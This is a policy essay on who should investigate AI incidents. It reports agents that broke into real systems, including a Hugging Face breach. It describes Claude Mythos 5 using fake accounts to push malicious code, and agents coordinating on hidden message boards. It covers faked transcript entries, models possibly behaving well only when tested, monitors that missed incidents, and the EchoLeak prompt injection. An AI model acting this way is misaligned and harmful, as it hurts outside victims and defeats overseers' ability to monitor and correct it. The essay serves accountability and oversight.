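
Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed in August, while gathering material for METR, that the first review had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

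Preparing for an outside investigator thus led Anthropic to find an incident that its own review had missed. This is a strong practical argument for bringing in outsiders routinely. As at OpenAI, the company's first selection of transcripts was incomplete, apparently because of haste. Anthropic said it had relied on a quick AI-led search because it wanted to disclose the incidents soon.

### A second set of records

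The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

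On 23 October AISI published an independent report on the behaviour alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had run the tests itself, so it did not depend on Anthropic to know which transcripts existed. The two agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum reported that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models realised they were being tested.

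The second explanation would be much more worrying, since a model that behaves well only under test could still do harm in use. If Anthropic or AISI had investigated alone, readers might have seen only one of the two explanations. AISI was independent of Anthropic, but it had an interest of its own because it was investigating the results of its decision to give Mythos 5 internet access. Giving access was its normal practice in such tests until it changed the policy.

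### METR's agreement with Anthropic

In its 9 September post, Anthropic also announced a signed agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents Anthropic had found. The terms look considerably better than OpenAI's. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for a wider pattern. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The investigation was to last eight weeks at first, compared with two days for OpenAI's, and the two sides can agree to extend it.

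If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. METR's list of publications included no report on the incidents as of 20 October, and none seems to have appeared by early December. Investigating four incidents could easily take more than eight weeks, so the delay alone is not suspicious. But until METR publishes, nobody can tell whether better access led to better findings.

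Much will also depend on who controls the text, and METR's other recent work for Anthropic is a mixed precedent. The terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) let Anthropic redact any part of the review or block it altogether. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to say when information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

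That was an honest way to handle the problem, and perhaps good enough for a study of how fast a company's research is going. But in an incident report, redactions on that scale could leave readers unable to check METR's explanation of why Claude broke into real systems.

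## Who may investigate AI incidents now, and which bodies are proposed

METR could investigate OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies agreed to it. As of December 2026, neither EU nor American law requires an outsider to find out why an AI model caused a serious incident, unless the case falls under an existing investigator's authority, as a fatal car crash or an unexplained death might.

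### Europe leaves the investigation to the company

The EU's AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that made the system, to investigate serious incidents. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, medical devices and critical infrastructure. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where it happened. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for any other serious incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

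The company must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes until it has told the authority. That is a good rule for AI, because a developer's natural response to a dangerous model is to retrain it or switch it off. But the company still decides which causes to look for, and Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish the findings.

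The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, such as ordering a recall. It can demand technical documents and training data. It can also see source code if other checks have proved insufficient and it needs the code to judge whether the system complies with the Act. A determined authority could use these powers to conduct a real investigation, but it has no duty to do so.

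Article 73 will probably have little effect until the EU's high-risk rules start, because it needs those rules to identify a high-risk system. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already apply. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, specifies how. For example, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and they are expected to analyze the root cause. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines. It can also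 demand information from a provider and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

This is probably the nearest thing in force to an outside investigator of AI developers, but OpenAI could have argued that the rules didn't cover the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because it was not on the market. The AI Office also shares enforcement with national authorities, and Gardhouse and colleagues think agents will make that division less clear. They add that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise, which governments struggle to pay for.

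### American states collect reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
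- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The deception clause doesn't apply to behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. Developers must report within 15 days to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must review the reports but need not investigate them.

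It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under this law. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception clause could apply. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, which suggests that the exception for tests didn't cover OpenAI. But the company could have argued that nothing its agents did materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A law that leaves doubt about whether the year's best-known AI incident had to be reported defines incidents too narrowly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026) concludes more mildly that California will need to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

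New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition, so it has the same gap. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sends their reports to a new office in the state's financial regulator, starting on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). State attorneys general can investigate under these laws, as they can under consumer protection law, but they would be looking for violations.

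Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has relied on a self-regulatory framework, and that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could prevent some incidents by finding weak safeguards. But after a serious incident at a client, an auditor would have an interest in showing that the safeguards had looked sound when it checked them.

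### Three investigators of digital failures

The United States once had an investigator for major computer break-ins, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021 and placed it in the Department of Homeland Security. Its members worked part-time and came from both government and industry. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a Google executive. The board had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

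The Cyber Safety Review Board's best work was its April 2024 report on Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called its security culture "inadequate". It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website for months, until the board had repeatedly asked about a correction. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

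So a board with industry members and no power to compel evidence can still be tough on a very large company. Someone else replaced Adkins as deputy chair for this review, which helped because Google competes with Microsoft. The victims included federal agencies, which buy a lot of Microsoft's software, and that probably helped too. A developer that sells little to the government would have less reason to cooperate. Even with Microsoft's help, the board never learned how the hackers got the key.

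The Cyber Safety Review Board was much weaker against the government. Biden's order had told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies, but it reviewed a flaw in widely used software instead and never returned to SolarWinds. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. Unlike the Chemical Safety Board, it had no statute protecting it. The bill reported in November 2026 would set up a board for both cyber and AI incidents.

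In the Netherlands and Finland, general accident investigators have taken on digital cases. The Dutch Safety Board, which can investigate almost any kind of accident, reported in 2021 on attacks that exploited a flaw in widely used remote-login software from the American company Citrix. It found that the national cybersecurity centre could not pass warnings to many of the organisations at risk, because its legal mandate covered mainly central government and vital services. The board also asked software makers to take more responsibility.

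Finland's Safety Investigation Authority investigated a break-in at Helsinki's education division in 2024. The intruder used a flaw in a remote-access server to get into a network drive holding tens of millions of files. A fix for the flaw was already available. The obvious technical recommendation is to install it, but an investigator also has to ask why nobody had done so and whether the city needed to keep so many old files about children and their parents.

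These cases are good evidence that an accident board can investigate an event with no wreckage, but weaker evidence that it could investigate an AI model, because engineers already understand how an unpatched server fails. To find out why 700 agents joined an attack, investigators have to read transcripts critically and design experiments on models, and neither board had to do anything like that.

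### What the proposals would change

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, inspired partly by the NTSB. He described three kinds of independent oversight: reviewing plans for major systems, monitoring systems in use, and analysing disasters. His main contribution was to treat software failures as accidents that outsiders could learn from, but he left much of the institutional design open.

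Arnold and Llerena's 2026 proposal for a federal investigator with subpoena power and its own technical staff is narrower and better suited to serious incidents. According to Common Dreams, investigations would open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident, the law would protect some confidential information, and a single agency would have priority.

The main bills in Congress, none of which is law, mostly aim to prevent or stop dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act (Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer), the FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) and the MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security.

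| Bill | Who would check developers | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER | Independent verification organisations | The government, if a model is dangerous |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval before release |
| AI Kill Switch | Homeland Security, from companies' incident reports | Homeland Security, by emergency order |

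In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a voluntary plan for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to having the evaluators.

These proposals differ considerably on the five questions about independence.

**Opening an inquiry.** Arnold and Llerena's proposed body could open a case without asking the company, but it would first have to hear about the incident. The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would help because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face breach. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill as introduced,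 developers would have had 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. Trahan has since revised the bill.

Arnold and Llerena would confine an inquiry to one incident, which protects a company from a search through everything it has done. But METR's inquiry was limited to agreed dates, so it could not examine the message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using since May. If Congress adopts the one-incident limit, it should let investigators trace a cause back in time and into other models. The Chemical Safety Board won a similar dispute in court when a company tried to restrict its questions to a single release.

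A subpoena is little use if the records no longer exist. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve model weights and telemetry, the data a system records about its own operation, to help investigators find out what happened (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). This is probably the most useful provision for an investigator in any of these bills. About three weeks after the Hugging Face attack peaked, the fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its records, including notes an agent had left itself on escaping its controls (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Perez surveyed forty AI laws and policies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and found none that fully specified what must be preserved when someone stops a system.

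Embedded evaluators would already know which logs a company keeps, so they would be less likely than METR to mistake a partial collection of transcripts for a full one. Under Amodei's plan they would still need the company's agreement, whereas the SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators a legal right to be embedded.

Arnold and Llerena would protect confidential information by statute. The investigator, not the company, should decide what counts as confidential, as the Chemical Safety Board does.

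Verification organisations are least independent if developers choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave good ratings to bad mortgage bonds while working for the banks that issued them. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verification industry remained independent. These reports would be useful, but it would be better for a public body to choose each developer's verifier and pay it from a levy on all developers.

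### Why the investigator should not approve models

A body that approves models has to decide quickly, often with poor evidence. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly released a new model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using it or a less restricted version. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, the government pointed to a known way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic restored access by 1 July, after training a filter to block the bypass.

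The order may have been a reasonable precaution, and a regulator sometimes has to act before it knows the cause. A safety investigator needs months, and needs company staff to volunteer facts that could embarrass them. Staff are unlikely to do so if the same official can take their product off the market the next day. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries and found that few tried to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. People will send fewer voluntary reports if a report can lead to a fine. A body that had approved the model would also have to judge its own decision.

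There is a case for letting one agency both investigate incidents and order fixes. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could test the model extensively, inspect some of its internal workings and then require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. This would avoid delays like the Chemical Safety Board's long and mostly fruitless wait for OSHA to write a dust standard. But separate bodies can get much of the same benefit if the law requires the regulator to respond publicly to the investigator's recommendations by a fixed date. In aviation, which Ortega uses as a model, the investigator and the regulator are separate agencies.

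The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power to approve models, but it faced a similar conflict when it reported on the harm from its own test of Claude Mythos 5. A full investigation would have established who at AISI approved the model's internet access, what risks they had considered and how quickly anyone noticed the harm. No one should have to answer those questions about their own colleagues, and Britain has no standing body that could have investigated instead.

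The SAFE AI Act would make such cases more likely, because government evaluators would be testing models inside every major developer. An evaluator who watched a test go wrong and raised no objection is a witness, so any law that creates government testers should bar an agency from leading the investigation if it tested, approved or bought the model. The law should also give the lead investigator the same access to the agency's records as to the developer's.

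### Where to put an investigator

Congress could assign AI incident investigations to a new board, a unit in an existing agency, the NTSB or accredited non-profits. None of them has enough qualified people, because few people can do this work and developers pay them very well. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another author had moved to the California office that receives SB 53 reports. These moves were not improper, but an investigator would be hiring from the same small group, and some of its staff would expect to work for a developer later.

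A unit in the Commerce Department would be the quickest to set up. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests advanced models, and the June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop. But the center tests models by agreement with their developers, and all three Commerce Department bills would put a regulator in the same department. An investigation unit there would have to criticise its colleagues, much as HSSIB would have had to criticise the Care Quality Commission.

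The NTSB already has subpoena power, legal protection for its reports and decades of experience in staying independent of the companies it investigates. It is also learning about AI by investigating driverless cars. The Dutch and Finnish cases suggest that a general board can adapt if it hires specialists. The danger is that AI would be a small and unfamiliar part of an agency that mostly handles aviation, and would get less attention whenever an airliner crashed.

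Non-profits such as METR have the best record so far on AI incidents. They can hire faster than a government and pay more, but they can't compel evidence or promise witnesses that their statements will stay out of court. Accreditation would help only if there were agreed standards to accredit them against. OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation relies partly on third-party audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the methods for those audits do not yet exist.

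A new board would be the most independent option, and it need not be expensive. The Chemical Safety Board has a budget of $14.4 million a year. An AI board would pay higher salaries and need a lot of computing power. METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits to analyse one incident, so ten analyses of that size would cost about $4 million. A board with twice the Chemical Safety Board's budget would still cost less than a third of what the June draft would have authorised for the Commerce Department's center.

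Political support may be harder to get than funding. In the spring of 2026 the White House wanted Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A board that can only investigate and recommend makes no rules, so it could be consistent with that position. But an administration that dismissed the cyber board might not want to be criticised by a new one.

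Secrecy could cause trouble with any of the four. Developers will object to showing outsiders how they train their models, and officials may want to classify whatever an investigator learns about hacking or biological weapons. Some of that information is dangerous, so the law could make it a crime for investigators and their contractors to leak it. The law could still require a public version of every report that states the causes and marks each omission. Without a public version, the government could use secrecy to hide its own part in an incident, as a company could.

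On balance, a small statutory board that hires non-profits for individual cases looks like the best choice. METR's researchers would then have legal access to evidence and would worry less about whether the developer invited them back. Until Congress creates such a board, an AI office within the NTSB would be a good substitute.

### The case against new duties

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, doubts that broad reporting mandates produce much useful information. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he warned that such mandates would be cumbersome for developers and could invite lawsuits. He preferred focusing on critical incidents that involve specific capabilities.

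He has a point about some of the bills. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report behaviour expressing an attempt to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators or circumvent safeguards. Developers run tests that look for this behaviour, and about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board at OpenAI. If each instance required a separate report, officials would receive many nearly identical forms and might miss the one that mattered. A developer should be able to file one report on a pattern, with the worst cases first.

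Duplicate reporting is a more immediate burden. A single incident could soon require reports to California within 15 days, to New York within 72 hours and to the AI Office on its own timetable, with each defining an incident slightly differently. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), so it would not replace stronger state laws. That is a sensible way to stop Congress from weakening the states' protections, but it would not reduce the paperwork. A common form accepted by all of these authorities would help developers a good deal without letting them hide anything.

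The worry that reporting incidents will invite lawsuits is harder to answer. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Bloomberg Government that reporting reduces the risk, because a company that has learned from incidents and made improvements can show due diligence. This is true if the company fixed the problem, but one that reported a fault and left it alone has given plaintiffs evidence that it knew. The public would probably be better off if that company feared a lawsuit, but its lawyers will advise it to report as little as the law allows.

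An investigation takes more work from a company than a report does, because engineers have to find records and answer questions while also trying to repair the damage. But few companies would be affected. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would generally cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A company of that size can spare a few engineers to help an investigator after its models have broken into someone else's computers.

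## Dividing the work between investigators and the developer

Investigators of AI incidents need the developer's engineers, but that doesn't mean the engineers should do every job they can. An engineer can help by explaining what a log entry means, but if the same engineer decides which logs the investigator sees, the company begins to shape the findings. The developer's role should therefore change from one stage of the investigation to the next, even when the investigator has the legal power to demand evidence.

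### How AI evidence differs from wreckage

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the job it was doing, including its tools and any text it read along the way. Cognitive errors are flaws in how it noticed, understood, decided or acted, and they usually have system or contextual factors behind them. An investigator needs several kinds of evidence to tell these apart:

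- **Activity logs.** Everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, with times, including any reasoning the model wrote out.
- **System documentation and access.** The exact version of the model, its settings, a log of recent changes and, after a severe incident, a chance to run the model.
- **Tool information.** Which tools the agent could use, what they allowed it to do, and what state they were in before and after.

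Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential information. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. But without the logs and the model's reasoning, outsiders could not tell whether the assistant had mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These two faults would probably need different fixes.

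A model that runs on its developer's computers can change overnight, unlike a cracked valve stored in a warehouse. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that a developer may update or retire a model before the investigation without telling anyone, so an outsider could be testing a different model from the one that did the damage. The paper calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties a piece of behaviour to the exact model and settings that produced it. Investigators don't yet have a standard way to get one.

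Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank AI evidence by how quickly it disappears. Data in the chips' memory can vanish between one request and the next, and the full text given to the model is usually lost unless someone logged it. The trained model and its training data last longest and are often the most useful for explaining what happened. The developer usually keeps both, so the people who first suffer the harm tend to have the least access to evidence of what caused it.

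A model may also behave differently each time it runs. One of Anthropic's internal models broke into outside accounts during a hacking exercise, identified them as real and stopped. The model usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same transcript. An investigator with only the original transcript would have thought the model safer than it was.

Even if the records survive, there may be far too many to read by hand, as METR found at OpenAI. Records from the next generation of models may also be harder to read. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had described its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable". He asked what OpenAI had done to check whether technical changes in the model would affect records of what agents do and why.

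### Notification and preservation

When an agent goes wrong in a developer's own test, the developer may be the only one who knows, but once other companies use the agent, someone else may well notice first. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An investigator should therefore accept reports from customers, employees and victims, and not rely on the developer to decide what is serious.

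Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must notify the developer (the "provider" in the Act) first and the authorities afterwards. Perez proposes that the company notify both at once. This is clearly better, because the developer still hears immediately and can stop the harm, but can't quietly settle on an explanation before the authorities know about the incident.

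Outsiders sometimes find what a developer has not reported. Blumenthal wrote in his letter that researchers had discovered nearly 20,000 posts left on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the activity by June, and Blumenthal asked why the company had not disclosed it.

Routine data deletion can destroy evidence after an incident. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing unless the law required it. A hospital might sign such an agreement for good privacy reasons, then discover after an incident that nobody had the logs. Customers that sign these agreements should have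 to keep their own logs.

The developer's duty to preserve evidence should begin when it learns of the incident, even if no official letter has arrived. The duty should cover the model's weights, settings and instructions, the logs and monitoring alerts, and employees' messages to one another about them. The developer must still be free to switch off or repair the live system, as long as it keeps a working copy of the version from before the change.

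Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend taking a cryptographic hash of the model's weights and other fixed files. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator who records the hash on the first day can check months later that the developer is running the same model, without taking the weights off the developer's premises.

### Scope and the choice of records

The developer should be able to propose a scope, because it may know of related events that others don't. But the investigator should set the scope and be free to widen it. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, had asked OpenAI how often its models had reached the internet without permission. He complained that the company acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote to its reply but declined to describe or count them. A safety investigator would need the power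 to follow up on such a footnote. It would also help if the law required developers to list, at the start of an investigation, every earlier incident involving the same model or the same kind of failure.

A well-meaning developer can probably do the most damage when choosing the records. Its engineers know where everything is, so it is easiest to let them select what looks relevant, but they will judge relevance by what they already think happened. OpenAI's first selection for METR missed most of the activity for this reason. The developer should instead list all its record systems and explain what each one contains. The investigator should write the search, and the developer's engineers can run it while the investigator watches.

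Someone then has to check what the search left out. Agents used one part of OpenAI's package software as their main message board. It held about 20 million entries, and METR worked with only the 1.2 million that began with the letters the agents used to mark their messages. With an OpenAI researcher's help, the team examined the other 18.8 million and confirmed that they did not look like messages. This check was sensible, but it would be even better if investigators could do it without the developer's help.

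Investigators could query the developer's systems themselves if they had a read-only account. Developers will resist this with some reason, because anyone who stole an investigator's password could reach the company's most valuable files. Letting investigators log in only on the developer's premises and recording every query would reduce the risk a good deal.

### Running the model again

Anthropic's review of its own incidents shows how much an investigator can learn by rerunning a model. In July 2026 the company said Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Its researchers then restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and changed the evidence it was given. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence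 was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims in July based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

Normally only the developer can run such an experiment on an unreleased model, because it has the model, the computers and the original test environment. But it could skew the results in its favour, for example by testing a version it has since repaired or reporting only some of the runs. The investigator should therefore write the plan beforehand, including the number of runs and what counts as a failure, and publish all the results. The developer's engineers can operate the equipment and criticise the plan, as a chemical company's engineers can when the Chemical Safety Board tests a valve.

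If a developer has locked a model away, as OpenAI did with its prototype, an investigator should be able to have it restarted on an isolated computer with no internet access.

### Interviews and analysis

Employees can give investigators leads that are not in any transcript. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why so many of them accepted assignments from strangers on a message board, but METR's terms did not allow it to find out whether it did.

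A company that chooses the interviewees can leave out someone who objected. Investigators should choose from a list of everyone who worked on the model, the test and the response, including contractors and people who have left. The employer's lawyer should not attend the interviews, though employees should be free to bring their own lawyers. Legal protection for their statements might also help.

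Once the investigators start interpreting the facts, the developer should only answer questions. Investigators also need their own computers, kept in the developer's building if the data can't leave it. METR's team wrote part of its first draft on OpenAI's premises. The next morning, OpenAI sent the team the draft and other material the team had collected. OpenAI may not have looked at any of it, but investigators should not have to wait for the company they are investigating to send them their own draft.

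It would help to have another developer's model read the transcripts while people check a random sample, but different models may make the same mistake. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. METR's first AI-run search for deception also missed the entries that agents had faked in their own transcripts. Investigators should therefore compare what an agent appears to have done with records it could not have altered, such as the victim's server logs.

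### Checking the draft and keeping secrets

A developer will notice technical mistakes in a draft that others would miss. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved a method after Anthropic commented, but changed no conclusions. Two weeks should usually be enough time for the developer to comment. The developer should have to give evidence for each correction, and the victim and the other companies involved should get the same draft on the same day. The investigator can print any comments on emphasis or tone in an appendix, with a reply.

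Publication is harder, because the developer may have a real case for secrecy. A detailed report could help rivals copy a training method or show hackers how to repeat an attack. On the other hand, other developers can't avoid a fault that nobody will describe to them. The answer should depend on the kind of secret:

- The investigator should hold back details of a security flaw until someone has repaired it, then publish them.
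- A general description of a training method will often be enough to explain a failure without giving rivals a recipe.
- Patients' names and other personal data should come out of any published transcript.
- Embarrassment is not a reason to withhold anything.

The developer should be able to ask for a redaction, but the investigator should decide. A judge with the right security clearance could settle disputes within a month or so. Outside review matters most when even describing the missing material would reveal the secret, because readers then have to trust whoever made the decision. METR had this difficulty with some of the redactions in its October assessment of Anthropic.

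Reviewers can sometimes publish criticism even when the company has a right to redact it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this disagreement even though Anthropic had redaction rights over the review. But criticism is harder for readers to assess if the company can remove the evidence behind it.

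Developers may also overestimate the danger of publishing raw records. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis. OpenAI did not release the logs Casar had asked for or the prompt it had given the agents. A competitor would probably gain little from the instructions for a hacking test that already has a published paper about it.

### Recommendations and follow-up

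A developer's engineers know which fixes are practical, and should put their advice in a public submission. The investigator should write the recommendations, because a company that drafts its own will be tempted to recommend what it has already done.

Checking whether a fix worked is difficult if the fault came from training. One possible method is to test models in a simulated version of the exercise that went wrong. Anthropic did this and found that Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. An outside body could run a similar test on each new model and publish the results.

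Investigators would have to keep the test secret, or developers could train their models to pass it. Even then, a low score would not prove that a model was safe. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, and the company is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

### Who else should take part

Victims can bring evidence that the developer doesn't control. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR's transcripts supported this. Victims also have the strongest reason to notice what is missing, as Molly Russell's family did. They should be able to propose questions, comment on test plans and see the draft. If there are thousands of them, they will need a representative. A victim that is a company may want to hide its weak security, so the investigator has to check its account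 too.

A company that deploys someone else's model holds much of the evidence about the context of an incident, including the instructions it gave the agent and the permissions it granted. The company will usually want to blame the model, while the developer will want to blame the deployment. This disagreement helps the investigator, who can ask each to look for flaws in the other's explanation.

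Employees need a way to take part that doesn't go through their managers. The Chemical Safety Board promises workers' representatives the same chance as the company to check a draft, and the same arrangement would work well at AI developers. Staff without a union could elect a representative.

Engineers at rival developers are among the few people who could tell whether OpenAI's explanation of a training failure made sense, but they have conflicts of interest. They would learn a lot from OpenAI's training records, and their employer would profit from a damning report. They might also be too lenient. If several developers use tests that contain impossible tasks, none of them will be eager to conclude that using such tests was reckless.

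Rival developers should have a narrow role. They could comment on the test plan, answer general technical questions and lend a model to read transcripts, as long as the transcripts stay on the investigator's computers. They should not see the developer's weights or training data, or help to write the findings. Academics, and engineers who left the industry some years ago, would be safer choices for those tasks, though their knowledge will be less current.

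### One hospital, investigated twice

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to merge duplicate patient records overnight. A software company built the agent on a developer's model and connected it to the hospital's records. One night the agent merges several hundred pairs of records that belong to different people with similar names, then deletes the originals. The next morning a nurse stops a colleague from giving penicillin to a patient whose penicillin allergy has disappeared from the record.

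Several things could have gone wrong. The developer had updated the model two days earlier. The hospital had told the agent to clear the backlog by morning, and the software company had given it permission to delete records. A scanned letter might have contained text that the agent took for an instruction.

Suppose the updated model actually treated an error message from the record-matching tool as a confirmation, and nothing then stopped it from deleting the originals. Suppose also that the developer's tests had shown this fault beforehand, and a manager had approved the update anyway. In both versions of the investigation, the investigator has the same legal powers, sets the scope and writes the report.

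In the first version, the developer is a party. Its engineers arrive within days, alongside people from the hospital, the software company and a patients' group. One engineer mentions that the update changed how the model handles errors from its tools, which no outsider would have known to ask about. The investigator plans a test that runs the old and new models 500 times each on invented patient records, and the new model fails far more often. The developer's engineers keep bringing up the hospital's hurried instruction, so the investigator tests that too and finds it makes little difference. Establishing these facts takes about two months.

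But nobody mentions the failed test. Perhaps the engineers on the team don't know about it, or perhaps they can guess what their employer would prefer. The investigator could demand the results of every test of the update, but she is getting so much help that she may not think to.

In the second version, the developer is only a compelled witness, and the investigation begins with a written demand for records. The developer's lawyers spend three weeks arguing about which records relate to the incident, then send an enormous number. The investigator did not expect the developer to volunteer anything and so asked for everything, which is why the records include the failed test.

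She takes much longer to understand the fault, because the change to error handling is one line among hundreds in a change log and no engineer points it out. She also needs a second order to get the old version of the model running. For months she suspects the hospital's instruction, until an engineer explains the change under oath. She takes perhaps eight months to establish the facts, and other hospitals continue to use the same model in the meantime.

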